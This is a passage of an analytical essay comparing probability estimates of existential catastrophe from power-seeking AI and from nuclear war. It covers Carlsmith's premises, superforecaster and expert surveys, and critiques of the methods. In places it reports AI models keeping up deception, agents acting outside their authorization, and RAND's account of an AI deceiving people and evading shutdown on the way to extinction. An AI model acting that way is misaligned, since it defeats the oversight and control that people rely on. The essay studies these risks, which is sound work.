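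Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked a group of superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on resolved questions, to estimate the probabilities of the premises. Open Philanthropy funded the work. Carlsmith reports their median answers as of May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The table shows them alongside his own estimates and those of three reviewers: the philosopher David Thorstad and the researchers Ben Garfinkel and Daniel Kokotajlo.

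| | Thorstad | Garfinkel | Superforecasters | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | 75% | 30% | 80% | 65% | 77% |
| Incentives | 20% | 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 0.1% | 15% | 58% | 40% | 75% |
| High-impact failures | 30% | 50% | 25% | 65% | 90% |
| Disempowerment | 0.5% | 30% | 5% | 40% | 95% |
| Catastrophe | 98% | 75% | 40% | 95% | 98% |
| Product of the six | 0.00002% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 5% | 44% |
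| Stated overall estimate | 0.00002% | 0.4% | 1% | 5% | 65% |

The disagreement is mainly about what would happen after advanced AI arrives, rather than how soon it will arrive. Thorstad is more confident than Carlsmith that it will come by 2070, but his overall estimate is more than 200,000 times lower. He doubts that AI agents would seek power in the way the argument requires. Several mathematical theorems are meant to show that agents with a wide variety of goals would do so, and Thorstad sets out five challenges to them in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. He is also sceptical that any loss of human power would be permanent. By contrast, Kokotajlo thinks a trillion-dollar failure would almost certainly end in disempowerment, because early accidents may never come or may not prompt an adequate response.

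The superforecasters' final estimate differs from Carlsmith's mostly because they disagree about whether people could regain control after a very large failure. The superforecasters' first four answers imply a 10% chance that misaligned AI does over a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, close to Carlsmith's 14%. Given damage on that scale, Carlsmith puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 38%, while the superforecasters' answers imply 2%.

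Part of the remaining gap comes from a disagreement about ethics. The superforecasters gave only 40% to the premise that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith replies that this is largely a philosophical question, on which a good forecasting record isn't much help. Replacing their 40% with his 95% would raise their product from 0.2% to 0.5%, still a tenth of his.

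He did not move far towards their view, because he found their written arguments unpersuasive and was unsure how much their records on shorter-term questions should count for a question about 2070. He said they had made him somewhat more sceptical of his own estimate. In separate questions, the same group gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe by 2200 from out-of-control AI, assuming that AI with broadly human abilities arrives by 2070. That is much higher than their 1%, but it covers another 130 years and uses a different definition of the AI.

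### Do long chains make the risk look too small?

The bottom two rows of the table don't always match. Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44%, but he believed the chance was 65%. The superforecasters' overall estimate was five times the product of their answers. In a comment on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Garfinkel wrote that he was surprised his answers implied 0.4%, and that he would have guessed a couple of per cent.

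Critics of long chains call this the multiple-stage fallacy, a term from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. One cause is that people avoid extreme probabilities. If each of six steps has a true probability of 95%, the product is 74%. An estimator who is uncomfortable going above 80% for any step will get at most 26%, and adding more steps makes the error worse.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute agrees that the risk is at least 5% but considers that figure much too low. He assigns 85% to timing, 95% to alignment difficulty and 95% to everything after that, which gives about 77%. He also thinks the argument should treat survival, rather than catastrophe, as the outcome that needs many things to go right. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's account, in which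 catastrophe requires every condition to hold, with Soares's, in which any one of several failures is enough.

With this reversal, the same caution raises the estimated risk. If survival depends on four conditions and a hesitant estimator gives each a probability of 80%, the chance of survival is 41% and the chance of catastrophe is 59%. So a long chain biases an estimate against whichever outcome the author puts at the end.

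Carlsmith accepts that his format may bias the result downward, but points out that a shorter argument can hide how many separate things must happen. Commenting on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he said that he did not think the solution was to stop splitting claims into parts. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that this is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of his original six premises.

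The superforecasters' mismatch may have another cause, the order of calculation. Their product multiplies the median answers to each premise, and taking medians before multiplying could produce some of the fivefold gap even if no one underrated a premise.

### When the premises share a cause

Assuming the earlier premises are true is harder than it sounds, because an estimator has to imagine a world where several bad things have already happened and work out what else would be true there.

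For example, much of the optimism about both high-impact failures and disempowerment depends on the hope that smaller disasters will frighten people into acting. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world is alert in this way. The two premises have probabilities of 35% and 10% in an alert world, and 95% and 70% in a careless one. The averages are 65% and 40%, which are Carlsmith's own figures, and their product is 26%. But the true chance of both is the average of 3.5% and 66.5%, which is 35%. A trillion-dollar failure is evidence that the world is careless, so the probability of disempowerment after one should be 54%, not 40%. With that correction, the whole chain gives 6.9% instead of 5.1%.

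Carlsmith may already have allowed for this when he chose 40%. If he didn't, the example shows the size of the error, which is modest compared with the differences between reviewers.

In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) raises a similar issue about a different model, in which humanity is safe if any one of several layers of protection holds. He argues that someone with no idea whether each layer will hold should assign a higher probability to disaster than a first calculation suggests, because of how the layers are related.

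### Routes that the chain leaves out

Carlsmith estimated only the risk from misaligned AI that seeks power. He excluded cases in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people, and cases in which a misaligned system causes a catastrophe without seeking power. Power-seeking AI could also arise even if one of his premises were false. For example, a company might build a dangerous agent out of scientific curiosity, or release one by mistake. A system too simple to meet his three-part definition might also seek power.

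For this reason Carlsmith describes the product as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI before 2070. As with Hellman's lower bound for nuclear war, this holds only if the probabilities in the chain are not too high, and Thorstad and Garfinkel think they are too high. The forecaster Eli Lifland, another of the reviewers, gave 30% for Carlsmith's scenario and 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI, so the routes omitted from the chain raised his estimate by between a sixth and a third.

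### Multiplying single numbers

Another objection is that each premise gets a single number, although nobody knows its probability precisely. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay Alex Bates posted under the name Froolow, used a simulation to show the effect. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk with questions adapted from Carlsmith's premises. He took the arrival of AI for granted, set no deadline, and excluded disasters that people cause on purpose. Before accounting for uncertainty, the answers implied a risk of 18.7%.

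Bates then had a computer pick one person's answer to each question at random, multiply the answers together, and repeat this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. He summarised the results with a geometric mean, which gives very low values more influence than an ordinary average does, and got 1.6%.

The results tend to be low because one low answer makes the whole product low, however high the others are. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves that result unchanged.

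Bates's 1.6% is much less convincing than his demonstration of spread. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 30%. Bates's method, the geometric mean, gives about 2%, but the overall chance of catastrophe is the ordinary mean, about 15%, and a bettor should use that number. The ordinary mean of Bates's own results was also around 15%, not far from where he started. A commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk* defended the geometric mean as a good default for combining forecasts from equally informed people, but noted that it has exceptions and that Ord has objected to it.

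Bates's method also mixes answers from different people. One person may think that alignment is unlikely to be difficult but that disaster is likely if it is, because they count only extreme cases as difficult. The method can combine that person's first answer with someone else's second, producing a combination that nobody believes. Bates acknowledges that correlations between the premises would undermine the method.

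One of his results does fit the other evidence. Respondents' answers about whether an AI's power-seeking would grow into the disempowerment of humanity best separated low-risk from high-risk results. The 14 self-described experts put the chance of this at about three in four, and the others at about one in two. Carlsmith and the superforecasters also differ most on this premise.

A spread of results still doesn't show how much evidence supports them. Lohn suggests asking experts for three numbers: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it won't, and how much they don't know. An expert who claims to know a lot might answer 25%, 75% and 0%, while one who claims to know almost nothing might answer 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6%. Both could report a 25% probability of catastrophe, because in each case the evidence against it is three times as strong as the evidence for it.

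### RAND's three routes to extinction

Carlsmith's premises could all come true without anyone dying, since people could survive with no say in their future. In 2025, researchers at RAND asked a narrower question, whether AI could cause human extinction. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes the three routes they examined: nuclear war, engineered pathogens and malicious geoengineering (deliberate damage to the climate). The researchers worked out what each route would require but did not estimate a probability.

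They expect a nuclear war fought with existing arsenals to leave survivors, so an AI system that started one could not kill everyone unless it had far more warheads or another way to kill the survivors.

They took pathogens more seriously. A sufficiently lethal and contagious disease, or several at once, might kill almost everyone. But an AI system would also have to find and kill the survivors, many of them in isolated places, presumably using machines that can operate without human help.

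The climate route would use gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. Enough of them could make the Earth uninhabitable, but producing that much would take industry on an enormous scale, and the work would have to go unnoticed or unopposed for a long time. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that Michael Vermeer, the study's lead author, considers nuclear war and climate change unlikely routes to extinction and pandemics a bigger threat. He thinks extinction through AI is possible but extremely difficult.

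For all three routes, the AI system would need extinction as a goal, or at least a goal that leads to it. It would also need control over weapons, laboratories or factories. It would have to deceive people or win their help until it was too late to stop it, and then keep itself running without them. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer says he worries more about pandemics and nuclear war than about AI.

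People who disagree about probabilities can still use these requirements. A government can watch for unexplained production of potent greenhouse gases whether it puts the risk at 10% or 0.001%. But the list covers only methods people have already thought of, and a system more capable than its designers might find another, or combine several that would each fail alone. This gap is a case of argument failure, and it limits how much the study can reassure readers about very advanced AI.

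RAND's conclusion is also compatible with Carlsmith's 5% estimate. If one in ten of the catastrophes he considers ended in extinction, the chance of extinction by 2070 would be about 0.5%. The rest would leave people alive but permanently powerless, an outcome RAND did not study.

### What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 bears on

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) compared Carlsmith's premises with the evidence available at the time. There were many cases of AI systems pursuing goals their designers had not intended, but no public example of a system seeking power as a result. The evidence has since grown, much more for some premises than for others.

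The evidence is strongest for the premises about timing and incentives. Companies now sell AI agents that plan, write software and operate other programs, and the agents' measured ability to complete tasks has risen quickly. This weakens Carlsmith's main doubt about incentives, that specialised systems without these abilities might handle most tasks. The measurements are less direct evidence of ability in military strategy or politics, where nobody can mark the answers.

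This evidence can raise the total only by a limited amount. If the premises about timing and incentives are both treated as certain, Carlsmith's original product roughly doubles, from 5.1% to 9.9%, while the superforecasters' product rises only from 0.2% to 0.3%. Rapid progress could have a larger indirect effect, because it would leave less time to learn how to control AI before the most capable systems arrive.

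Experiments on deception now offer some evidence about how difficult alignment is. In 2021 Carlsmith called deception "a fairly specific behavior" whose frequency was hard to predict. Lohn cites evidence of AI models that kept up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time, but adds that experts still don't know when a model would begin to deceive people or how society would respond. He raises similar doubts about a study in which AI models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. It is unclear how far real leaders would follow such advice, and the simulations resembled the Cold War of around 1960 more than today's world, which has more rival powers. The study also concerns a risk outside Carlsmith's chain of premises, since a model can give disastrous advice without seeking power.

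AI developers have also disclosed incidents in which their agents acted outside their authorization. These incidents are relevant to alignment difficulty because they happened despite the developers' training and safeguards. How much they should change an estimate depends on how likely they would be if alignment were fairly easy. Suppose an analyst starts with Carlsmith's 40% and thinks such incidents had a 90% chance of occurring by now if alignment is hard and a 45% chance if it isn't. Bayes' theorem then raises the 40% to 57%, and the probability of the whole chain from 5.1% to 7.3%. If the analyst thought the incidents were equally likely either way, both estimates would stay the same.

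The incidents provide less evidence about high-impact failures. An agent that exceeds its permissions to finish a task is not necessarily trying to gain and keep power, and the damage so far is far below a trillion dollars. Small failures are also the early warnings that Carlsmith hoped for, so their effect on the estimate depends partly on how developers and governments respond. The chance of a much larger failure should fall if they fix the underlying problem and rise if they carry on as before.

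No incident has tested the premise on disempowerment, which accounts for most of the disagreement between Carlsmith and the superforecasters. In each incident, people regained control, but of systems much weaker than the ones Carlsmith describes, so counting those recoveries would be as misleading as counting nuclear near misses. Knowing exactly how often agents break their rules wouldn't tell us whether a more capable system could resist correction, or whether it would kill anyone if it did. Tests can measure some of the abilities on RAND's list, such as deceiving people or designing a pathogen, and developers use similar tests to assign risk levels. But tests can't measure whether the survivors of an attack would recover. No test can check the premise on catastrophe either, because it depends on what would make a future without human control good or bad.

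## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments on AI and nuclear war

Hellman estimated the risk of nuclear war and Carlsmith estimated the risk from AI, so differences between their results may partly reflect differences in how the two men make estimates. Asking the same people about both risks avoids this problem. The two main studies that did this are a 2008 conference survey and a 2022 forecasting tournament.

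### The 2008 conference survey

Participants at the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in Oxford (17–20 July 2008) received an informal questionnaire about disasters that might happen before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports their median answers for three levels of severity.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
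|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |

Respondents thought nuclear war was twice as likely as AI to kill a billion people, but only a fifth as likely to kill everyone. Dividing the median estimate for extinction by the median for a billion deaths suggests that one in ten nuclear wars that killed a billion people would end in extinction, whereas an AI that killed a billion people would kill everyone. This is only a rough calculation, because the median answers for the two outcomes may come from different people.

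Sandberg and Bostrom advise taking the results "with a grain of salt", and they don't report how many people answered. They left out blank answers, which would make the medians too high if some respondents meant a blank as zero. They also mention unpacking bias, the tendency to give a larger total when a question lists the causes separately. The results show no obvious sign of it, since the estimates for the separate causes of extinction add up to about 17% and the median for extinction from any cause was 19%. But respondents also had unlisted dangers in mind, such as a totalitarian world government.

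That 19% is close to Ord's 2020 estimate of one in six for existential catastrophe from all causes. ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species* (2025), notes the similarity but stresses that both numbers are subjective. They are also hardly independent, because Ord worked at the same Oxford institute as Sandberg and Bostrom.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage they could also read other teams' arguments. Each team wrote a summary of its reasoning, but members kept their own forecasts and could change them until 31 October.

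Tournaments normally reward accuracy once the answer is known. That can't work for human extinction by 2100, because nobody would be alive to reward if it happened, and forecasters would have to wait more than 70 years for their reward if it didn't. The institute therefore used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. If those forecasters are careful and well informed, the best way to predict their answers should be to study the evidence carefully. The institute also gave prizes for well-argued explanations.

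*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested the method by randomly assigning people to different incentives on questions with checkable answers. Those who predicted other forecasters' answers were as accurate as those scored on the real outcomes, and both groups did better than a control group. But the method also rewards people for repeating a mistake they expect everyone else to make. A test on checkable questions can't show how common such mistakes are on questions about extinction.

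In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. An infinite impact includes extinction but also a permanent collapse that leaves survivors, so neither definition matches it. The same forecasters' estimate of infinite impact should therefore be at least as high as their estimate of extinction.

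| Median probability by 2100 | 2008 conference | 2022 superforecasters | 2022 experts on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 5% | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI extinction | 5% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 10% | 4% | 8% |
| Nuclear extinction | 1% | 0.074% | 0.55% |

(For 2008, "catastrophe" means at least a billion deaths, which is slightly more than 10% of today's population.)

All three groups considered AI more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction, by a factor of about five. For catastrophe, the superforecasters and the conference participants thought nuclear war was the more likely cause, while the experts thought AI was. The expert estimates came from separate groups, specialists in AI for one risk and 13 specialists in nuclear weapons for the other, so only the superforecasters and the conference participants compared the two risks.

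Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe helps explain the pattern. For nuclear war, the ratio is about one in 54 for the superforecasters and one in 15 for the experts. For AI, it is about one in six for the superforecasters and one in four for the experts. Both groups apparently thought that survivors would be much safer after a nuclear war than after an AI catastrophe, presumably because an AI, unlike a bomb, could seek out survivors.

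The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20% and the chance of extinction at 6%. The superforecasters gave lower estimates of 9% and 1%, though a 9% chance of catastrophe is still substantial.

### What the forecasters argued about

Superforecasters and nuclear experts largely agreed about the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon. The superforecasters gave a 4% chance that one would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030, and the experts gave 4.5%, although only four experts answered. But the experts' estimate was twice the superforecasters' for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100, and more than seven times as high for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war.

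Some forecasters thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that a global war would. One team observed that most research on nuclear winter seems to come from people who have campaigned for arms control, but said it couldn't tell whether the frightening models or the campaigning came first. Those who thought extinction very unlikely pointed to people in remote places that nobody would have a reason to attack, such as Pacific islands and the Arctic tundra.

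Teams also argued about the base rate. The most common answer was zero, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than 10% of humanity. Others counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons, which gives one or two events in 77 years, depending on whether the two bombings count separately. Some of those who started from zero used the "rule of three", under which an event that hasn't happened in *n* trials is very unlikely to have a probability above 3/*n* per trial. For 77 years that limit is 3.9% a year. Because it is an upper limit rather than a best estimate, anyone who used it as a forecast would start very high. One team found that the choice of base rate could change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

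The superforecasters doubted both that very powerful AI systems were coming soon and that such systems would kill everyone. Some saw the recent progress as more of the hype that had preceded earlier disappointments. They also argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult logistically, and that an AI system would gain little by tracking down millions of people in remote places.

### Why the two sides did not converge

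People who start with different views and share their evidence should usually move closer together. The tournament's participants exchanged millions of words, but their views did not converge, which *Forecasting existential risks* (2023), the full report on the results, calls its most puzzling scientific finding. They disagreed most about AI.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked mainly for evidence that supported what they already thought. This would be easier on questions about 2100, where forecasters don't risk being embarrassed by the result soon. Karger and colleagues report, as evidence, that people who were very worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. These people also overestimated how worried others would be.

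The second finding is hard to explain without some kind of bias, but the first can be explained without it. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's argument expects the danger to come from systems much more capable than today's, so they should give ordinary short-term forecasts and high long-term ones.

The discussions may also have been too shallow to change anyone's mind. Some participants later complained that many team-mates barely took part and that some answers were incoherent, for example giving an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050. One superforecaster thought 59 topics were too many and that the teams should have concentrated on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. These are anecdotes, but the institute's next study tested the idea.

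*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the institute's follow-up, brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly. The concerned group, all experts, gave a median 20% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, most of them superforecasters, gave 0.12%. After weeks of discussion on this subject alone, neither group moved much towards the other, so lack of time can't be the main reason for the gap.

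Participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between the two groups by only about one percentage point. The groups were much closer when asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of bad outcomes, including a large fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's 40%. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how fast the danger will arrive and what form it will take.

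McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for better questions of this kind in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, asked which future events would change their estimates of the risk, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions.

### What the resolved questions show

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes, including those for four measures of AI progress. Three are standard tests of AI models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025.

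| AI result that occurred | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts, but overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Across all resolved questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. Both groups easily beat members of the public, but the typical participant did worse than either of two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend.

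The superforecasters' errors about how fast AI would improve are only limited evidence that their 0.38% estimate for AI extinction is much too low. In a follow-up survey, some of them gave a 0.225% chance of AI extinction by 2100, rising to 1% if human-level or similarly transformative AI arrived by 2070. Being certain of its arrival would therefore raise their estimate more than fourfold, but still leave it well below the experts' 3%. Most of their optimism comes from what they expect to happen after such AI exists, which test scores don't directly measure.

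The more accurate forecasters also disagreed about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so we can't decide which side to believe by picking out the best short-term forecasters.

Even with a perfect record of outcomes, it would take many questions to tell whether the superforecasters or the experts were more accurate. If AI has not wiped out humanity by 2100, that result will favour the superforecasters by only 1.027 to 1, because their median gave it a 99.62% chance and the experts' median gave it 97%. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 112 independent questions like this, all ending without a disaster. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every small risk eightfold for an entire career with little damage to their score.

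Short-term questions about AI differ from this because their answers are surprising often enough for forecasters to learn from them. But they test knowledge of how quickly AI improves, while predicting extinction also requires judging how governments would react, whether people could switch a system off and how survivors would cope. The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

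### Larger surveys of each risk

The institute's 2024 nuclear study asked 110 experts and 41 experienced forecasters about a less severe outcome, a nuclear event that kills more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert gave it a 5% chance and the median forecaster 1%. The forecasters' answer is hard to reconcile with the tournament two years earlier, in which superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance of nuclear war killing more than 10% of humanity by 2050. Any such war would also kill more than 10 million people, so the 2024 figure should have been higher, after a small allowance for its deadline being five years earlier. However, the panels had different members, and the forecasters may have meant only "unlikely" by both 1% and 1.83%.

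Pax Sapiens' *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, a summary of the 2024 study, lists a conflict between Russia and NATO first among the major risk factors. Participants also assessed 23 policies, including a communication network that could withstand cyberattacks and would link all nuclear-armed states, and national reviews to find weaknesses that could lead to an accidental launch. The participants came mainly from the United States, Western Europe and South Asia. Few had worked in government or the military, so few would have known first-hand how a leader decides whether to launch, which is one of the least certain inputs in the models of nuclear war.

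The largest surveys on AI come from AI Impacts, a research group that questions people who have published at leading machine-learning conferences. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes the 2016 survey, which was sent to 1,634 researchers and asked them to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence". The median for an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a median of 2% for the same kind of question, which another team asked researchers in 2019. In that survey, 11% of respondents were certain that the outcome would be good, which the paper suggests may be overconfident.

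"Extremely bad" could cover outcomes much milder than extinction, so AI Impacts added a more specific question in later surveys, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 it divided the respondents among three versions of this question, which differed only in the cause and the time period. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) sets out all three.

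| Cause and period in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems, no time limit | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The second version describes only one way AI advances could lead to disaster, so its probability can't be higher than the first version's. Its median was still twice as high. Each person saw only one version, so no one contradicted themselves, but the group's answers can't all be right. Naming a mechanism probably made the disaster easier to imagine. The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, so whether a newspaper can report that "most AI researchers" see a risk of that size depends on the wording.

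AI Impacts published its newest survey of researchers in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024, before the 2026 incidents in which AI agents acted outside their authorization.

### How the question changes the answer

How a question is asked can affect estimates far more than whether experts or superforecasters answer it. When the tournament's organisers surveyed the public, one version of a question about existential risk produced a median of 5%, and another produced a median of one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The second version asked for odds instead of a percentage and gave different examples of probabilities, so either change could have caused the drop.

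Very small probabilities are awkward to express as percentages, so many people who think something is very unlikely will write 1%. The public's median for nuclear extinction was 1% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. The superforecasters, who are used to small probabilities, gave 0.001% for 2030, a thousandth of the public's figure. But asking for odds can bias answers in the other direction, since examples such as death by lightning encourage people to think of odds in the millions. Neither format reveals a "true" opinion, because many respondents probably don't have a precise number in mind until asked.

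The experts may have been influenced in a similar way. The background material for the tournament's AI question listed seven earlier estimates: four of exactly 5%, one of 10%, one of 0–10% and one of 0.05%. The experts' median was 3%, perhaps because they were reluctant to go far from those figures. But the superforecasters saw the same list and gave much lower estimates.

Forecasts may also depend on the order of the questions and how they divide up a subject. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. It asked others when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, after asking about particular jobs such as truck driver and surgeon. The two milestones are nearly the same, but respondents gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second only by 2116. Thinking about individual jobs may have reminded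 the second group of practical obstacles. Any chain of premises about AI has to start with a date for its arrival, so a 69-year shift could change the final estimate for this century considerably.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the first version of the 2023 question. The mean is higher because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. If nine people say 1% and one says 90%, the median is 1% and the mean is 9.9%. The median describes a typical respondent and barely changes if a few people misread the question or answer to send a message. The mean is the right number for someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be the one who understands the risk. In this survey the mean is about three times the median, so a report that uses only one of them can make the results look more or less alarming.

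The same paper describes a survey of the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard University. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' median. Presumably this is mostly because worried people are more likely to attend. The paper also mentions smaller differences between the surveys. For example, the audience chose from ranges instead of giving their own number, and AI had progressed for more than two years between the surveys.

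Surveys of researchers have a milder form of this problem. The response rate in the AI Impacts surveys was 21% in 2016, 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. If 37.8% of the 2023 respondents gave at least a 10% chance of disaster, the share among everyone AI Impacts contacted could be anything from 6% to 91%, depending on the views of those who didn't respond, though neither extreme is plausible. AI Impacts offered payment and said little about the content in advance, which should have reduced the bias, but the 85% who didn't respond could easily be somewhat more or less worried on average.

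In the tournament, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major danger. The two groups' forecasts may therefore differ partly because the groups come from different social circles. Some of the experts presumably joined the movement because their research had already worried them, so the percentages don't show whether the worry or the involvement came first.

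It is also unclear who counts as an expert on human extinction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many highly skilled AI researchers knew little about the basic ideas of AI safety. Researchers can also know how to train a model without knowing how states respond to emergencies. People who have studied AI risk for years know the arguments better, but most of them chose the subject because they already found it alarming.

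### Collections of published estimates

Some people collect estimates that others have already published instead of surveying a group. Aird's 2020 database is the most careful example. More recent lists usually give each person's "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* gives the extremes as 99%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and effectively zero, from Yann LeCun.

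Unlike a survey, a list of well-known people's probability estimates has no defined population. It includes only those willing to give a number, which leaves out many who think the question is meaningless, and the people listed were not all answering the same question. Geoffrey Hinton has put his own estimate above 50%, but gives 10–20% after taking account of what other people think. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave about 50% for humanity irreversibly damaging its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20% for an AI takeover. Shane Legg's 5–50%, which still appears in such lists, dates from a 2011 interview.

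How some of these numbers were produced is also a reason for caution. Aird quotes Christiano as saying of an earlier estimate, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number." The 2018 model that put the loss from nuclear war at 0.29% of humanity's future a year took its damage figures from a questionnaire that Denkenberger sent to 31 researchers. Seven replied, including Denkenberger himself. When Sandberg adapted the same model, he got 0.051% a year, less than a fifth as much.

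### Are the numbers too unreliable to guide policy?

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should disregard estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI.

One argument about expert estimates rests on a premise about political legitimacy: a government that restricts what people may do, for example by requiring a licence to develop AI, owes them reasons they could accept without sharing its beliefs. On this view, an expert's bare probability isn't such a reason, so the estimate needs a method that outsiders can check.

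It is hard to estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction in a way that others can check. There are no comparable past cases to count, as an insurer does when estimating the chance of a car accident from millions of similar drivers. There is also no theory of how advanced AI would behave, whereas astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact partly from physical laws. The published estimates for AI all rest on judgement.

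That leaves subjective forecasts, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at other questions doesn't make these trustworthy. Overestimating the probability of a rare event barely worsens a forecaster's score, as the 1.027-to-1 calculation above illustrates. After the essay appeared, the institute published results showing no link in the tournament between accuracy and views on extinction, which also strengthens this part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case.

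They also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to work on it and to answer surveys about it. This premise is weaker because, although selection probably raises the estimates, the superforecasters' underestimates of AI progress are an error in the opposite direction, and nobody knows which is larger. The conclusion doesn't depend on this premise, since an estimate can be unreliable without being biased.

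Critics of this position reply that people who refuse to name a probability still use one implicitly. *Big Bang, Low Bar* similarly argued that doing nothing is also a choice. Suppose a safety rule would cost $100 billion and reduce the risk of human extinction from AI by a tenth, and that a government values each of the world's 8 billion lives at $1 million. The rule is worth its cost if the risk is above about 0.0125%, or one in 8,000. A government that accepts those values and rejects the rule to save money is acting as if the risk were lower than that.

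In this example the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% lead to the same decision, so the eightfold disagreement doesn't matter. In the tournament itself, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the various threats to humanity, despite their different estimates. If the rule cost $10 trillion, however, the break-even risk would be 1.25%, and the rule would be justified on the experts' figure but not on the superforecasters'. There is no reliable way to choose between the two figures.

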